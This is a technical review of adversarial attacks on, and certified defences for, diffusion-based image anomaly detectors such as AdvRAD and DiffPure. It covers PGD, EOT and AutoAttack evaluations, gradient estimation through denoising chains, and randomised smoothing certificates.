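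Training on images with added Gaussian noise did not by itself help other detectors. Under attack, CFA averaged 0.027 and FastFlow averaged 0.005.

### Attacks that average over the noise

With EOT over 20 noise draws, the average robust AUROC on ViSA fell from 0.813 to 0.739 under the l-infinity budget and from 0.881 to 0.873 under the l2 budget. Cao and colleagues call the effect slight, which is fair for the averages. But Candle fell from 0.633 to 0.462, which is below chance, and Cashew from 0.724 to 0.512, which is close to chance. Plain PGD had clearly missed effective perturbations in these categories, and an attack using more than 20 draws might find others.

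The BPDA result adds little because BPDA was a weaker attack than plain PGD on MVTec AD, where AdvRAD scored 0.883 under BPDA and 0.811 under PGD. This is expected because AdvRAD's one-step restoration already has an exact gradient for each noise draw, and replacing it with an approximation loses information.

AutoAttack, a more serious test, combines several attacks, including a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size and a search that needs no gradient. A version for randomised detectors adds EOT. The results are in the paper's appendix and cover only four categories of MVTec AD.

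| Category | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.996 | 0.969 | 0.765 | 0.734 |
| Grid | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Toothbrush | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.736 | 0.658 |
| Wood | 0.983 | 0.952 | 0.723 | 0.648 |
| Average | 0.996 | 0.969 | 0.801 | 0.756 |

The average for these four categories was 0.213 lower under AutoAttack with EOT than under PGD at the same budget. The four were among the strongest under PGD. If the other eleven lost as much on average, the figure for the whole collection would drop from 0.811 to about 0.60. This is a guess, because the losses vary widely and Grid lost almost nothing, but 0.811 probably overstates how well AdvRAD withstands attacks.

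The drop from 0.969 to 0.801, which was most of the total fall, came before AutoAttack added EOT, so the noise in the gradient was not the PGD attack's only weakness. Another may have been the score itself. Because the score is the largest value in the error map, its gradient at each step reflects only the worst spot. When that spot improves, another becomes the worst, and the attacker could go back and forth between them. An attack on the average error over the whole defect might work better, but Cao and colleagues don't report one.

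Attacks can only give an upper limit on robustness, since a stronger attack may always exist. An extension of AdvRAD uses randomised smoothing to guarantee a minimum AUROC against small l2 perturbations.

### Later attacks and rival detectors

Nobody else seems to have published an attack on AdvRAD. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (Khan and Krawczyk, 2025) discusses AdvRAD as earlier work but omits it from its comparison of robust detectors.

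The closest independent evidence concerns GLAD, a newer detector that also restores images with a diffusion model. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025) attacked it in *PatchGuard* with 1,000 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. Its AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.118 on MVTec AD and from 0.995 to 0.086 on ViSA. Using a diffusion model clearly does not protect a detector by itself. But we can't infer from this result how AdvRAD would do, because GLAD restores and scores images differently and the budget was four times the one for AdvRAD. At 8/255, AdvRAD's noise would be only about five times as large as the perturbation at each pixel, instead of 21 times.

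Recent robust detectors mostly rely on adversarial training instead of diffusion, and they make artificial defects because they lack real ones to train on. PatchGuard distorts part of a normal image and trains a vision transformer to find the distorted region while under attack. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) describes COBRA, which distorts normal images heavily and trains a network to separate the distorted copies from the originals. Khan and Krawczyk leave their main network unchanged. They use DINOv2 features to compare each patch of an image with patches from a few normal images, and defend this comparison with random shifts of the image and a small network that cleans the features.

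| Detector | Attack | Budget | Clean, MVTec AD | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRAD | PGD | 2/255 | 0.939 | 0.811 |
| COBRA | PGD, 1,000 steps, 10 starts | 2/255 | 0.891 | 0.751 |
| PatchGuard | PGD, 1,000 steps | 8/255 | 0.881 | 0.711 |
| DINOv2 patches with defence, 4 normal images | PGD with EOT and BPDA | 8/255 | 0.977 | 0.671 |
| GLAD | PGD, 1,000 steps | 8/255 | 0.993 | 0.118 |

AdvRAD has the highest score under attack, but the attacks differ too much to rank the detectors. The AutoAttack results are more informative. PatchGuard scored 0.711 under PGD and 0.708 under AutoAttack, and COBRA scored 0.751 and 0.770, so PGD was already about as strong as the more elaborate attack against these two detectors. AutoAttack lowered AdvRAD's score far more than PGD did, so AdvRAD's PGD result is less trustworthy.

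The figures for the rival methods also have problems. COBRA's AUROC for carpets rises from 0.607 on clean images to 0.849 under attack, and PatchGuard's for capsules rises from 0.718 to 0.796. A working attack cannot improve detection, because the attacker could leave the images alone. Either PGD went wrong in these categories or the tables contain errors.

Khan and Krawczyk also show that purification before a detector doesn't have to fail. Their small network cleans features rather than pixels, and its training penalises any change to clean features. On clean images, the detector scored 0.977 with the defence and 0.975 without it. Under ordinary PGD at 8/255, the defence raised the AUROC from 0.258 to 0.762. The adaptive attack, which averages over the random shifts, lowered that to 0.671. DiffPure's failure may therefore have more to do with how much of the image it redraws than with where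 the purifier is placed.

### From scratches to whole-image outliers

Industrial defects suit AdvRAD unusually well. Photographs of one product look alike, so a model can learn what belongs at each position, and the average error map for normal images is meaningful. A defect covers a small area, so the model can repair it from the surroundings. By contrast, CIFAR-10 photographs have no common layout, and an SVHN image has no normal region from which the model could repair the rest.

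AdvRAD's noise level may also be too low to erase an anomaly. In the restorations by Graham and colleagues, outliers began to look different only after level 100, the level AdvRAD uses, so a model trained on CIFAR-10 could restore a house number nearly unchanged. The argument that restoration erases the anomaly along with the attack would then fail. More noise might erase the house number, but it would also damage the restorations of normal photographs.

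AdvRAD's score also depends on pixel errors, which tend to be lower for SVHN images than for CIFAR-10 photographs. Step 4 of the score takes an absolute value, so unusually low errors also count as suspicious, but this can't help much. If the average error at some position is 0.001, an error of zero deviates from it by only 0.001, while a badly restored detail in an ordinary photograph can deviate by far more. If the SVHN failure appears on clean images, making the detector robust to attacks won't fix it.

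Mirzaei and colleagues tested COBRA, a detector that doesn't use diffusion, on whole-image outliers under attack. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the outliers, COBRA scored 0.985 on clean images and 0.786 under PGD at 4/255. With CIFAR-100 as the outliers, it scored 0.760 and 0.633. COBRA needs no class labels or pretrained network, but it trains on distorted images that amount to a guess about what outliers look like. Among diffusion-based detectors, the one by Graham and colleagues is the natural candidate for the same test, though its reliance on LPIPS gives an attacker a second target.

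## Does random noise in the detector stop gradient attacks?

Drawing fresh noise for every score might protect a detector from gradient attacks in two ways. The noise could be so much larger than the perturbation that the network receives almost the same input with or without it. Or the perturbation could still affect the network, but the noise could make the gradient hard to estimate. In the second case, the protection lasts only until someone runs a more thorough attack.

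Most of the evidence comes from classifiers. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) tested DiffPure, the purifier described earlier, with a classifier behind it. The paper reported that the classifier still labelled 70.64% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Later attacks have cut this figure, called robust accuracy, to about 43%.

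### Averaging the gradient over noise draws

EOT deals with randomness by attacking the average score. Write the score for image x and noise draw ε as A(x, ε). The distribution of the noise doesn't depend on the image, so the gradient of the average score is the average of the gradients, which an attacker can estimate from N draws:

∇E[A(x, ε)] = E[∇A(x, ε)] ≈ (1/N) · Σ_i ∇A(x, ε_i)

If the gradient at a pixel varies between draws with standard deviation σ, the average of N draws has a standard error of σ/√N. If the true gradient is 1 and σ is 5, the standard error is 1.12 with 20 draws and 0.22 with 500, so taking 25 times as many draws makes the error five times smaller.

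Under an l-infinity budget, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. If the errors are normally distributed, one draw gives the right sign 58% of the time, averaging 20 draws gives it 81% of the time, and averaging 500 gives it almost always. Pixels that move the wrong way cancel some of the progress from the others. If these odds are the same for every pixel, a single PGD step has 16% of its full effect with one draw and 63% with 20.

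Taking many small steps with one draw each also averages out the noise. In the same example, if the true gradient stays the same throughout the run, each pixel ends up on average fewer than three steps from the correct edge of its budget. Plain PGD can therefore work against a random detector if its steps are small enough and it takes enough of them.

Averaging can also hide useful gradients. If the gradients from half the draws point toward a brighter pixel and the rest toward a darker one, their average is close to zero, even though some perturbation may work against half of the draws. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that this makes EOT a weak test of purifiers. Their attack concentrates on the vulnerable draws instead, and they report that it is effective within 10 to 30 iterations.

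### Gradients through a chain of network calls

For a one-step score, each noise draw takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and the gradient is exact for that draw. An attack with 100 PGD steps and 20 draws per step needs 2,000 of these pairs per image. The detector by Graham and colleagues restores each image from 100 noise levels using 5,050 network calls, so the same attack would need about ten million pairs.

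Scoring at more noise levels increases compute by the same factor for the defender and the attacker, but the defender has to score every incoming image, while the attacker only needs the extra compute for the images they attack. If each level has its own noise draw, averaging over levels also removes some of the gradient noise that the attacker would otherwise need EOT to average out.

Computing a gradient through a long chain also takes a lot of memory, because ordinary software stores the network's internal values from every call. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) found that at most 20 denoising steps fit in 40 GB.

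Checkpointing lets an attacker compute the exact gradient without running out of memory. The attacker stores only the intermediate images and the noise draws, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) reports that this doubled the running time but kept memory use constant. On a purifier based on another kind of generative model, the ordinary method ran out of memory after 150 steps, while checkpointing handled 1,500.

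The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, computes the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the denoising equation. It uses constant memory and is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim show that it can be misleading, using SODEF, a defence that doesn't use diffusion, as an example. The classifier alone had a robust accuracy of 53.69%. Adding SODEF appeared to raise this to 57.76% when the attack used the adjoint method, but lowered it to 49.28% with the full gradient.

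A shortened chain removes the same total noise in fewer steps, such as five. The attacker computes an exact gradient through the short chain and uses that gradient to attack the full chain. Lee and Kim call the short chain a surrogate process and recommend it when the full chain doesn't fit in memory.

BPDA avoids backpropagating through the chain by using a simpler stand-in for the backward pass. Against a purifier, the usual stand-in assumes that purification returns the image unchanged. On a pixel reconstruction score, ‖x̂ − x‖², this gives a gradient of zero, because if the restoration x̂ moves exactly as x does, their difference never changes. An attacker could instead hold x̂ fixed, which gives the gradient 2(x − x̂), and hide an outlier by moving it towards its own restoration. In the Gaussian-pixel example, where one-step denoising multiplies the noised pixel by c, the true gradient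 for a given noise draw is 2(1 − c)(x − x̂), which has the same sign. With a real network, holding x̂ fixed misses any perturbation that works by changing the restoration.

### DiffPure under better gradients

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) also attacked DiffPure with exact gradients in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, and lowered its robust accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53%. The table compares evaluations on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, though not all use the same classifier or sample of test images.

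| Evaluation of DiffPure | How the attack obtains gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method, with AutoAttack | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint method, with PGD | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened chain, with PGD | 46.84% |
| Chen and colleagues | Exact | 44.53% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 42.75% |
| Du and colleagues | BPDA | 86.08% |

Most of the drop came from replacing the adjoint method, and going from a shortened chain to exact gradients made little difference. The number of noise draws does not explain the drop, since Nie and colleagues, Lee and Kim, and Du and colleagues all averaged over 20. DiffPure's robustness was therefore overstated mainly because the gradients through a long chain were inaccurate. That error doesn't arise for one-step detectors, so we can't assume their results are inflated as much.

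A weak attack can also fail to show which design is worse. Lee and Kim tested GDMP, a purifier that steers the restoration towards the input image. Under BPDA, its robust accuracy was 75.23% without steering, 75.59% with steering by squared pixel error and 74.02% with steering by SSIM. Under PGD through a shortened chain, the figures were 38.44%, 24.06% and 6.88% respectively. Steering made GDMP much easier to attack, but the BPDA results barely showed this.

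*Keep It Real* (2025) describes a similar failure on a diffusion purifier. An attack that used gradients from a stand-in U-Net left accuracy at 69%, about the same as adding random noise. A second attack lowered accuracy to 28.1% on average and took two days on two high-end graphics cards.

### What the noise contributes

The argument that noise hides the perturbation comes from a theorem by Nie and colleagues, which shows that the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images falls as noise increases. The theorem doesn't establish how small the divergence is at the noise level a purifier uses. A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an L2 norm about ten times the standard deviation of DiffPure's noise in that direction. As with AdvRAD, the noise can hide the change at each pixel without hiding the whole pattern.

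More noise improves robust accuracy up to a point. In *ADBM*'s (2024) tests of DiffPure, increasing the noising steps from 100 to 150 raised robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%. Lee and Kim found that robust accuracy peaked at around 200 steps and then declined.

Noise added during restoration seems to matter less than it first appeared. Nie and colleagues found a robust accuracy of 70.64% with a sampler that adds fresh noise throughout restoration and 39.86% with a deterministic one, and they attributed the gap to randomness. Lee and Kim made a similar comparison using direct gradients. At noise level 100, the random sampler scored 44.77% and the deterministic one 37.15%. At level 200, the scores were 50.43% and 51.29%. Most of the earlier gap may therefore have come from an attack that worked poorly on the random sampler.

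*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests the role of randomness by giving the attacker the noise draws in advance. It concludes that purifiers do not really remove perturbations and depend on randomness to evade effective attack directions. This counts against the explanation that noise drowns out the perturbation, but it doesn't mean that randomness helps only by making the gradient hard to estimate. An attacker who doesn't know the draws can't tailor the perturbation to them and needs one that works for most draws, even if they can compute the average gradient perfectly.

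The diffusion model's training data also matters. Du and colleagues attacked purifiers that were trained on different image collections but protected the same kind of classifier, one for CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy was 35.48% for the purifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 37.89% for one trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. It was only 7.65% for one trained on photographs of food, although clean accuracy was still 82.75%. Noise alone therefore can't explain the protection. If the same holds for detectors, outliers may be easier to attack than normal images, because the model was not trained on anything like them.

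### From a classifier's label to a detector's score

A purifier can fail because the attacker steers the diffusion model or because part of the perturbation survives and fools the classifier behind it. Chen and colleagues blame the classifier, because they observed that attacks did not make the diffusion model output an image of a different class, though the model did not fully remove the perturbation. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argue in *DiffBreak* (2024) that gradient attacks effectively target the diffusion model instead.

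The disagreement matters for detectors because a pixel reconstruction detector has no classifier, so an attacker who wants to hide an outlier has to make the diffusion model restore it well. The results for DiffPure may overstate the danger to such a detector if Chen and colleagues are right, but the danger is more direct if Kassis and colleagues are. A detector that uses LPIPS is exposed in both cases because LPIPS contains a classification network.

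*TARO* (2026) reports that a classifier with one-step denoising before it had 0.0% robust accuracy against a version of the *DiffBreak* attack that averages over 20 draws. The attack makes smooth, broad changes that resemble natural variation in images, and unlike PGD, it doesn't limit how much each pixel can change. The result is a reason for caution about one-step restoration, but it doesn't show how a detector would perform when each pixel can change by at most 2/255.

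Attacks that use exact gradients don't always defeat a diffusion-based score. Chen and colleagues built a classifier that picks the class with the lowest weighted noise-prediction error, so its score is based on the ELBO. Its robust accuracy was 75.67% under adaptive attacks, including ones with exact gradients, and they found that the gradient varied very little between draws. However, this version first adjusts the image to raise its likelihood, and robust accuracy was only 35.94% without that step. The classifier also compares errors between classes for the same image, while a detector compares errors between images.

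Even a poorly estimated gradient is useful against a detector, because any shift in the detector's continuous score can reverse the order of some pairs of images. An attack on a classifier gains nothing unless the label changes. Suppose the scores of normal images and outliers follow bell curves with standard deviation 1 and averages 2 apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, and that one PGD step with a perfect gradient would move each group by 1 towards the other, which would lower the AUROC to 0.50. With the gradient noise from the earlier example, the same step would give an AUROC of about 0.88 with one draw and 0.70 with 20, so the detector would look much more robust than it is.

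The attacker may also be able to submit the same image repeatedly. If the detector draws new noise each time and an attacked outlier has a 10% chance of scoring below the threshold, 22 submissions give it about a 90% chance of passing at least once. A robust AUROC computed from one score per image doesn't measure this risk. Kassis and colleagues include it in their evaluation and conclude that diffusion purification "collapses".

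Averaging the score over several draws makes an outlier less likely to pass by luck. If the outlier's average score is 1.28 standard deviations above the threshold, it passes 10% of the time on a single draw. Averaging ten draws reduces the random variation and lowers that chance to about one in 40,000. Averaging doesn't help once the attacker has pushed the average score below the threshold. Lee and Kim found something similar for classifiers, where combining up to 40 purification runs raised clean accuracy but left robust accuracy about the same.

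A detector could instead derive its noise from the image file, so that the same file always gets the same score. But changing one pixel by one brightness step would produce new noise. An attacker who knew how the detector derived the noise could also compute the score in advance.

### Standards for testing a randomised detector

*Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test judges a random defence by its average output, and that an attacker must estimate this average from enough draws before claiming success. Du and colleagues follow this rule by saving the attacked images and scoring them again with 50 fresh draws. They repeated one test three times on the same 60 images. Robust accuracy ranged from 48.3% to 58.3% with one draw per image, and from 55.0% to 58.3% with 50 draws.

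Testing an attack with fresh draws of the noise can also show that it was weaker than it seemed. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported a robust accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure. Du and colleagues ran the same attack, scored the resulting images with 50 fresh draws, and got 61.57%. They warn that an evaluation overstates an attack if it counts an image as broken as soon as one random draw causes a misclassification.

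The same mistake is easy to make with a detector. If PGD runs for 1,000 steps and keeps the image with the lowest score, it partly selects for noise that happened to lower the score. Even if the perturbation had no effect, the lowest of 1,000 independent scores would be about 3.2 standard deviations below the average. The final score should therefore come from new noise draws that were not used to choose the image.

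Outlier detectors have mostly been tested with long attack runs. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2024) uses PGD with 1,000 steps, AutoAttack and an adaptive version of AutoAttack. The tests of COBRA, described earlier, ran 1,000 steps from each of 10 starting points, for a total of 10,000 gradients per image. That is a demanding test for a deterministic detector like the one in *RODEO*, which scores an image using a trained classifier. Restarts help an attack that gets stuck in a poor region, but they don't average out gradient noise within a run.

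The adaptive attack that Khan and Krawczyk ran on their few-shot detector averages over only 10 random shifts per step and uses BPDA for the shift. On MVTec AD it lowered the AUROC to 0.671, compared with 0.762 under 20-step PGD. On ViSA it was slightly weaker than PGD, with an AUROC of 0.625 compared with 0.618. An attacker who knows the whole defence can always use the simpler attack, so the adaptive attack can't have found the best perturbations on ViSA. The PGD result is therefore the better estimate of robustness on that dataset, and the true value may be lower.

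No single attack is reliably the strongest. Lee and Kim recommend PGD with EOT over AutoAttack for purifiers, because DiffPure scored 46.84% under PGD with EOT and 63.60% under AutoAttack. On AdvRAD, however, AutoAttack did far more damage than PGD. Khan and Krawczyk argue that AutoAttack doesn't directly apply to their detector, because AutoAttack requires a classifier's outputs. When an adapted version of AutoAttack is available, it makes sense to run both attacks and report the lower result.

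Approximate gradients remain common in 2026. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 69.08% for its purifier under a deterministic BPDA attack, and *NADD* (2026) uses approximate gradients where it can't compute full ones. Given the DiffPure results, robustness figures based on approximate gradients are weak evidence unless an attack with exact gradients confirms them.

Attacks on one-step detectors don't need to approximate the gradient to save memory, so the main open question is how many noise draws are enough. Cao and colleagues reported results for AdvRAD with 20 draws but not with more. Repeating their attack on a few dozen images with 100 and then 500 draws would show whether more draws lower the AUROC further.

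## What randomised smoothing can guarantee

Measuring robust AUROC with an attack gives only an upper limit, while randomised smoothing gives a lower limit. Smoothing turns a detector into a slightly different one whose decision provably stays the same under every perturbation up to a certain l2 length. It requires many evaluations per image, and the lengths it covers tend to be short.

### A majority vote over noisy copies

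Take a detector that answers "normal" or "anomaly". The smoothed detector adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image many times, runs the original detector on each noisy copy, and gives the majority answer. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the majority answer can't change while the perturbation is shorter than

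R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.125 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.16.

A perturbation of length r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The proof shows that the worst case is a flat boundary between the two answers, with the shift pointing directly towards it. In that case, p falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half when r = R. In the example, where p is 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.1 can't lower it below about 0.68.

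This argument doesn't depend on the network or its gradients, so a poorly estimated gradient can't inflate the result. But the guarantee covers the stability of the detector's answer, not its correctness, so an attacker who has used a larger perturbation to push an outlier far below the threshold may get a certificate for the wrong answer.

Cao and colleagues add a second layer of noise to the input itself to obtain the certificate. The Gaussian noise already in AdvRAD can't provide it, because the score also depends directly on the original input.

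### The number of draws limits the radius

A detector has to estimate p from a finite number of draws. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a certified radius needs a confidence bound on that estimate. If all n draws agree and the permitted error rate is 0.1%, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n). This limits the radius even for an image on which the detector would always give the same answer.

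| Draws, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.9993 | 3.20σ |

A hundred times as many draws only about doubles the radius. Raising σ is much cheaper, but stronger noise makes defects harder to see.

### AdvRAD's certified AUROC

A certified radius depends on the threshold, so Cao and colleagues define a certified AUROC that covers all thresholds. At radius r, a part counts as correctly classified only if the smoothed detector correctly labels it defective or normal and certifies that label to a radius of at least r. The table gives their results for four categories of MVTec AD.

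| Category | σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 0.0625 | 0.999 | 0.957 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottle | 0.125 | 0.999 | 0.978 | 0.920 | 0 |
| Bottle | 0.25 | 0.665 | 0.473 | 0.288 | 0.124 |
| Grid | 0.125 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0 |
| Grid | 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| Toothbrush | 0.125 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.972 | 0 |
| Toothbrush | 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.981 | 0.917 |
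| Wood | 0.125 | 0.983 | 0.940 | 0.848 | 0 |
| Wood | 0.25 | 0.960 | 0.886 | 0.792 | 0.667 |

The zeros probably come from the sampling rather than from a real collapse in performance. Each one is at a radius of 1.6σ or more, while every other entry is at 0.8σ or less. The paper doesn't state the number of draws, but at 99.9% confidence any number from 30 to 122 would produce this pattern. With 100 draws, for example, the largest radius that could be certified is 1.5σ, so even a perfect detector would have a certified AUROC of zero at 1.6σ. With 1,000 draws the limit would be 2.46σ, and most of these entries would probably be well above zero.

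The fall for Bottle at σ = 0.25 is a real failure, because the noise reduces the AUROC to 0.665 even at radius 0, where there is no attack. Cao and colleagues call this a major limitation, since strong noise can hide the features that mark a part as defective. Grid loses almost nothing at the same σ, so the best noise level depends on the product, and an operator without labelled defects would have trouble choosing it.

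The certificates apply only to the smoothed detector, not to the ordinary one it was built from. *Position* (2025) makes the same point about smoothing in general. This distinction explains an apparent contradiction in the toothbrush results. AutoAttack with an l2 budget of 0.2 lowered the ordinary AdvRAD's AUROC to 0.842, yet the smoothed detector's AUROC is guaranteed to be at least 0.917 for perturbations of that length. If both figures are right, smoothing made this detector more robust. Smoothing did not clearly help for Bottle, where the smoothed detector can't exceed 0.665 at σ = 0.25, while the ordinary one still scored 0.876 under the strongest l2 attack that Cao and colleagues tried.

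### The expected score and the median

The theorem behind these figures wrongly states that if more than half of the noisy copies score above the threshold h, the expected score stays above h for every perturbation shorter than R. The paper gives no proof, and the printed theorem also uses one symbol for both the random noise and the perturbation.

Suppose the threshold h is 1, and the noisy copies of an image score 1.1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The theorem gives a radius of 1.28σ, but the expected score is 0.99, which is below the threshold even without a perturbation. The median score is 1.1. The theorem holds if "median" replaces "expected score", because the median is above h when a majority of copies score above h.

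The table's figures may still be right despite this correction. If the radii and the decisions both came from the same count of noisy copies on each side of the threshold, the figures are right for a detector that takes a majority vote. However, the paper describes making the decisions from the expected score. AdvRAD's score is the largest value in an error map, so a few noisy copies with very high scores could pull the average well above the median. The majority vote and the average score would then give different decisions for some images.

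Randomised smoothing can guarantee bounds on the average score if the score has fixed limits, but these bounds can be very loose. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and an image's average is 0.01. For a perturbation of length σ, the worst-case argument shows only that the average stays between 0.0004 and 0.092.

For this reason, *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) uses percentiles instead of averages. For a perturbation of length r, the median score stays between two percentiles of the unperturbed image's noisy scores, at the levels Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ). With σ = 0.125 and r = 0.1, these are the 21st and 79th percentiles. The certified AUROC is then the probability that the 21st percentile for a random defective part exceeds the 79th percentile for a random normal one. *FS-IQA* (2025) uses median smoothing for another real-valued score, estimated image quality, but adds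 the noise to features instead of pixels.

### How much a radius of 0.2 covers

The largest certified radius is 0.2, but changing every value in the image by 2/255, as the l-infinity budget allows, gives a perturbation of length about 3.5. The certificate therefore does not cover an attacker who changes the whole image by that amount. Within a length of 0.2, an attacker could change about 650 values by 2/255 each, which is a patch of roughly 15 × 15 pixels in three colours.

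More sampling would not close the gap. Covering a length of 3.5 with 10,000 unanimous draws would require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is more than the full range from black to white. The draws would also take about 83 minutes per image at AdvRAD's half a second per draw.

These comparisons assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1, which the paper doesn't state. Diffusion models usually work on a scale from −1 to 1, which doubles every distance. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), which applies one-step diffusion denoising to classifiers, halves its certified radii for this reason. If Cao and colleagues measured the radius on the −1 to 1 scale without halving it, the 0.2 would be 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale.

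Small images are much easier to certify. A change of 2/255 in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an l2 length of only 0.43. *Diffusion Models Are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024) reports an ELBO-based classifier that certifies over 70% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, which covers every l-infinity perturbation of up to 2/255. The classifier chooses between classes and doesn't detect outliers, but the result suggests that a useful certificate for CIFAR-10 against SVHN may be possible. The certificate wouldn't correct a reversed ranking, since a certified AUROC can't be higher than the smoothed detector's AUROC on clean images.

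### A diffusion denoiser before a classifier

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) uses diffusion with a classifier-based detector, which treats an image as an outlier if its highest class probability is low. The detector requires class labels, and the full method, DISTRO, also uses sample outliers in training, so it is outside the unsupervised setting.

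DISTRO adds Gaussian noise to the image and removes it with one call to a diffusion model, at the level where (1 − ᾱ(t))/ᾱ(t) = σ². The classifier then gives its class probabilities. Separately, a second network called the discriminator looks at the original image and estimates the probability P_in that it is in-distribution. With K classes, the final probability of a class is

P(class) = P_in · P(class | in-distribution) + (1 − P_in)/K

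When P_in is close to zero, every class gets about 1/K, so the classifier can't be confident whatever it makes of the image.

This structure provides the first guarantee. Interval bound propagation carries the range of permitted pixel values through the discriminator, layer by layer, and gives a limit on P_in under any attack in that range. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and an attacker who may change each pixel value of an outlier by up to 0.01, or about 2.5/255, the guaranteed AUROC averages 0.595 over several outlier datasets. The diffusion model contributes nothing to this guarantee, and ProoD, the same design without the denoiser, has a guaranteed AUROC of 0.596.

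The second guarantee comes from smoothing. Let p now be the highest class probability after averaging over the noise. If p is above one half, Franco and colleagues prove that no perturbation shorter than σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can raise it above

√(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p) + p

For σ = 0.12 and p = 0.6, a perturbation of length 0.03 can't raise the confidence above 0.80. The formula is correct but often useless, because the upper bound it gives exceeds 1 once p is above about 0.66.

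For this guarantee, the paper reports an average AUROC of 0.890 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.524 for ProoD. The calculation doesn't support calling this figure "guaranteed". The paper computes the ceiling for both normal images and outliers, and the ceiling rises with p, so ranking images by ceiling is the same as ranking them by p. Images with p at or below one half have no ceiling under the theorem and receive a score of 0, the best possible result for an outlier. The figure is therefore close to an ordinary AUROC for the smoothed classifier on clean images. The calculation doesn't use a particular attack length, because any radius above zero qualifies.

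For example, ATOM, another detector in the comparison, has a "guaranteed" AUROC of 0.972, but none of its CIFAR-10 classifications could be certified because slight noise makes it reject the images as outliers.

A sound version would need little more computation. For any p, the worst-case argument limits the confidence after a perturbation of length r to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). A perturbation of length 0.05 could therefore raise an outlier's confidence from 0.2 to at most 0.34. Comparing these limits for outliers with the clean scores of normal images would give a lower bound on the AUROC when the attacker perturbs only the outliers.

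The denoiser helps the classifier tolerate noise. At σ = 0.12, DISTRO certified the correct class with some positive radius for 82.8% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 33.9% for ProoD. Under an l-infinity attack with a budget of 0.01, DISTRO's average OOD AUROC was 0.832 and ProoD's was 0.642. When Franco and colleagues retrained the methods with the same classifier architecture, the gap shrank, with DISTRO scoring 0.717 and ProoD 0.646. They also observe that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective, so part of the gain may come from weak gradients.

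The denoiser can also cause errors. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) finds that the denoiser misestimates the added noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. As a remedy, the paper proposes an adversarial training objective that targets the noise estimate.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

No newer certificate for a diffusion-based image detector seems to have appeared. The closest recent work is by Liu and colleagues, who certify anomaly detectors for time series such as sensor readings. They measure perturbations by dynamic time warping, a distance that lets each point match a slightly earlier or later one, so a short delay counts for little. Their method draws 1,000 noisy copies of the input, removes some of the noise, takes the median score and converts the l2 radius into a warping distance. Removing noise doesn't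 weaken the guarantee, because the guarantee covers any processing after the noise is added.

The trade-off between noise and detection appears here too. For the COUTA detector on the SMAP dataset, raising σ from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the average certified radius from 0.007 to 0.202 but lowered the AUROC from 0.997 to 0.958. On the SMD dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.977 at σ = 1.0 to 0.822 at σ = 2.0. Moderate noise sometimes improved detection. On SMAP, the AUROC rose from 0.958 without smoothing to 0.998 with σ = 0.5.

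*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certificates with actual attacks. In every test, the smoothed detector withstood a larger share of attacks than the certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to conservative confidence bounds from only 200 draws. But the attacks came from a substitute model, without gradients from the detector itself, so a stronger attack might close much of the gap.
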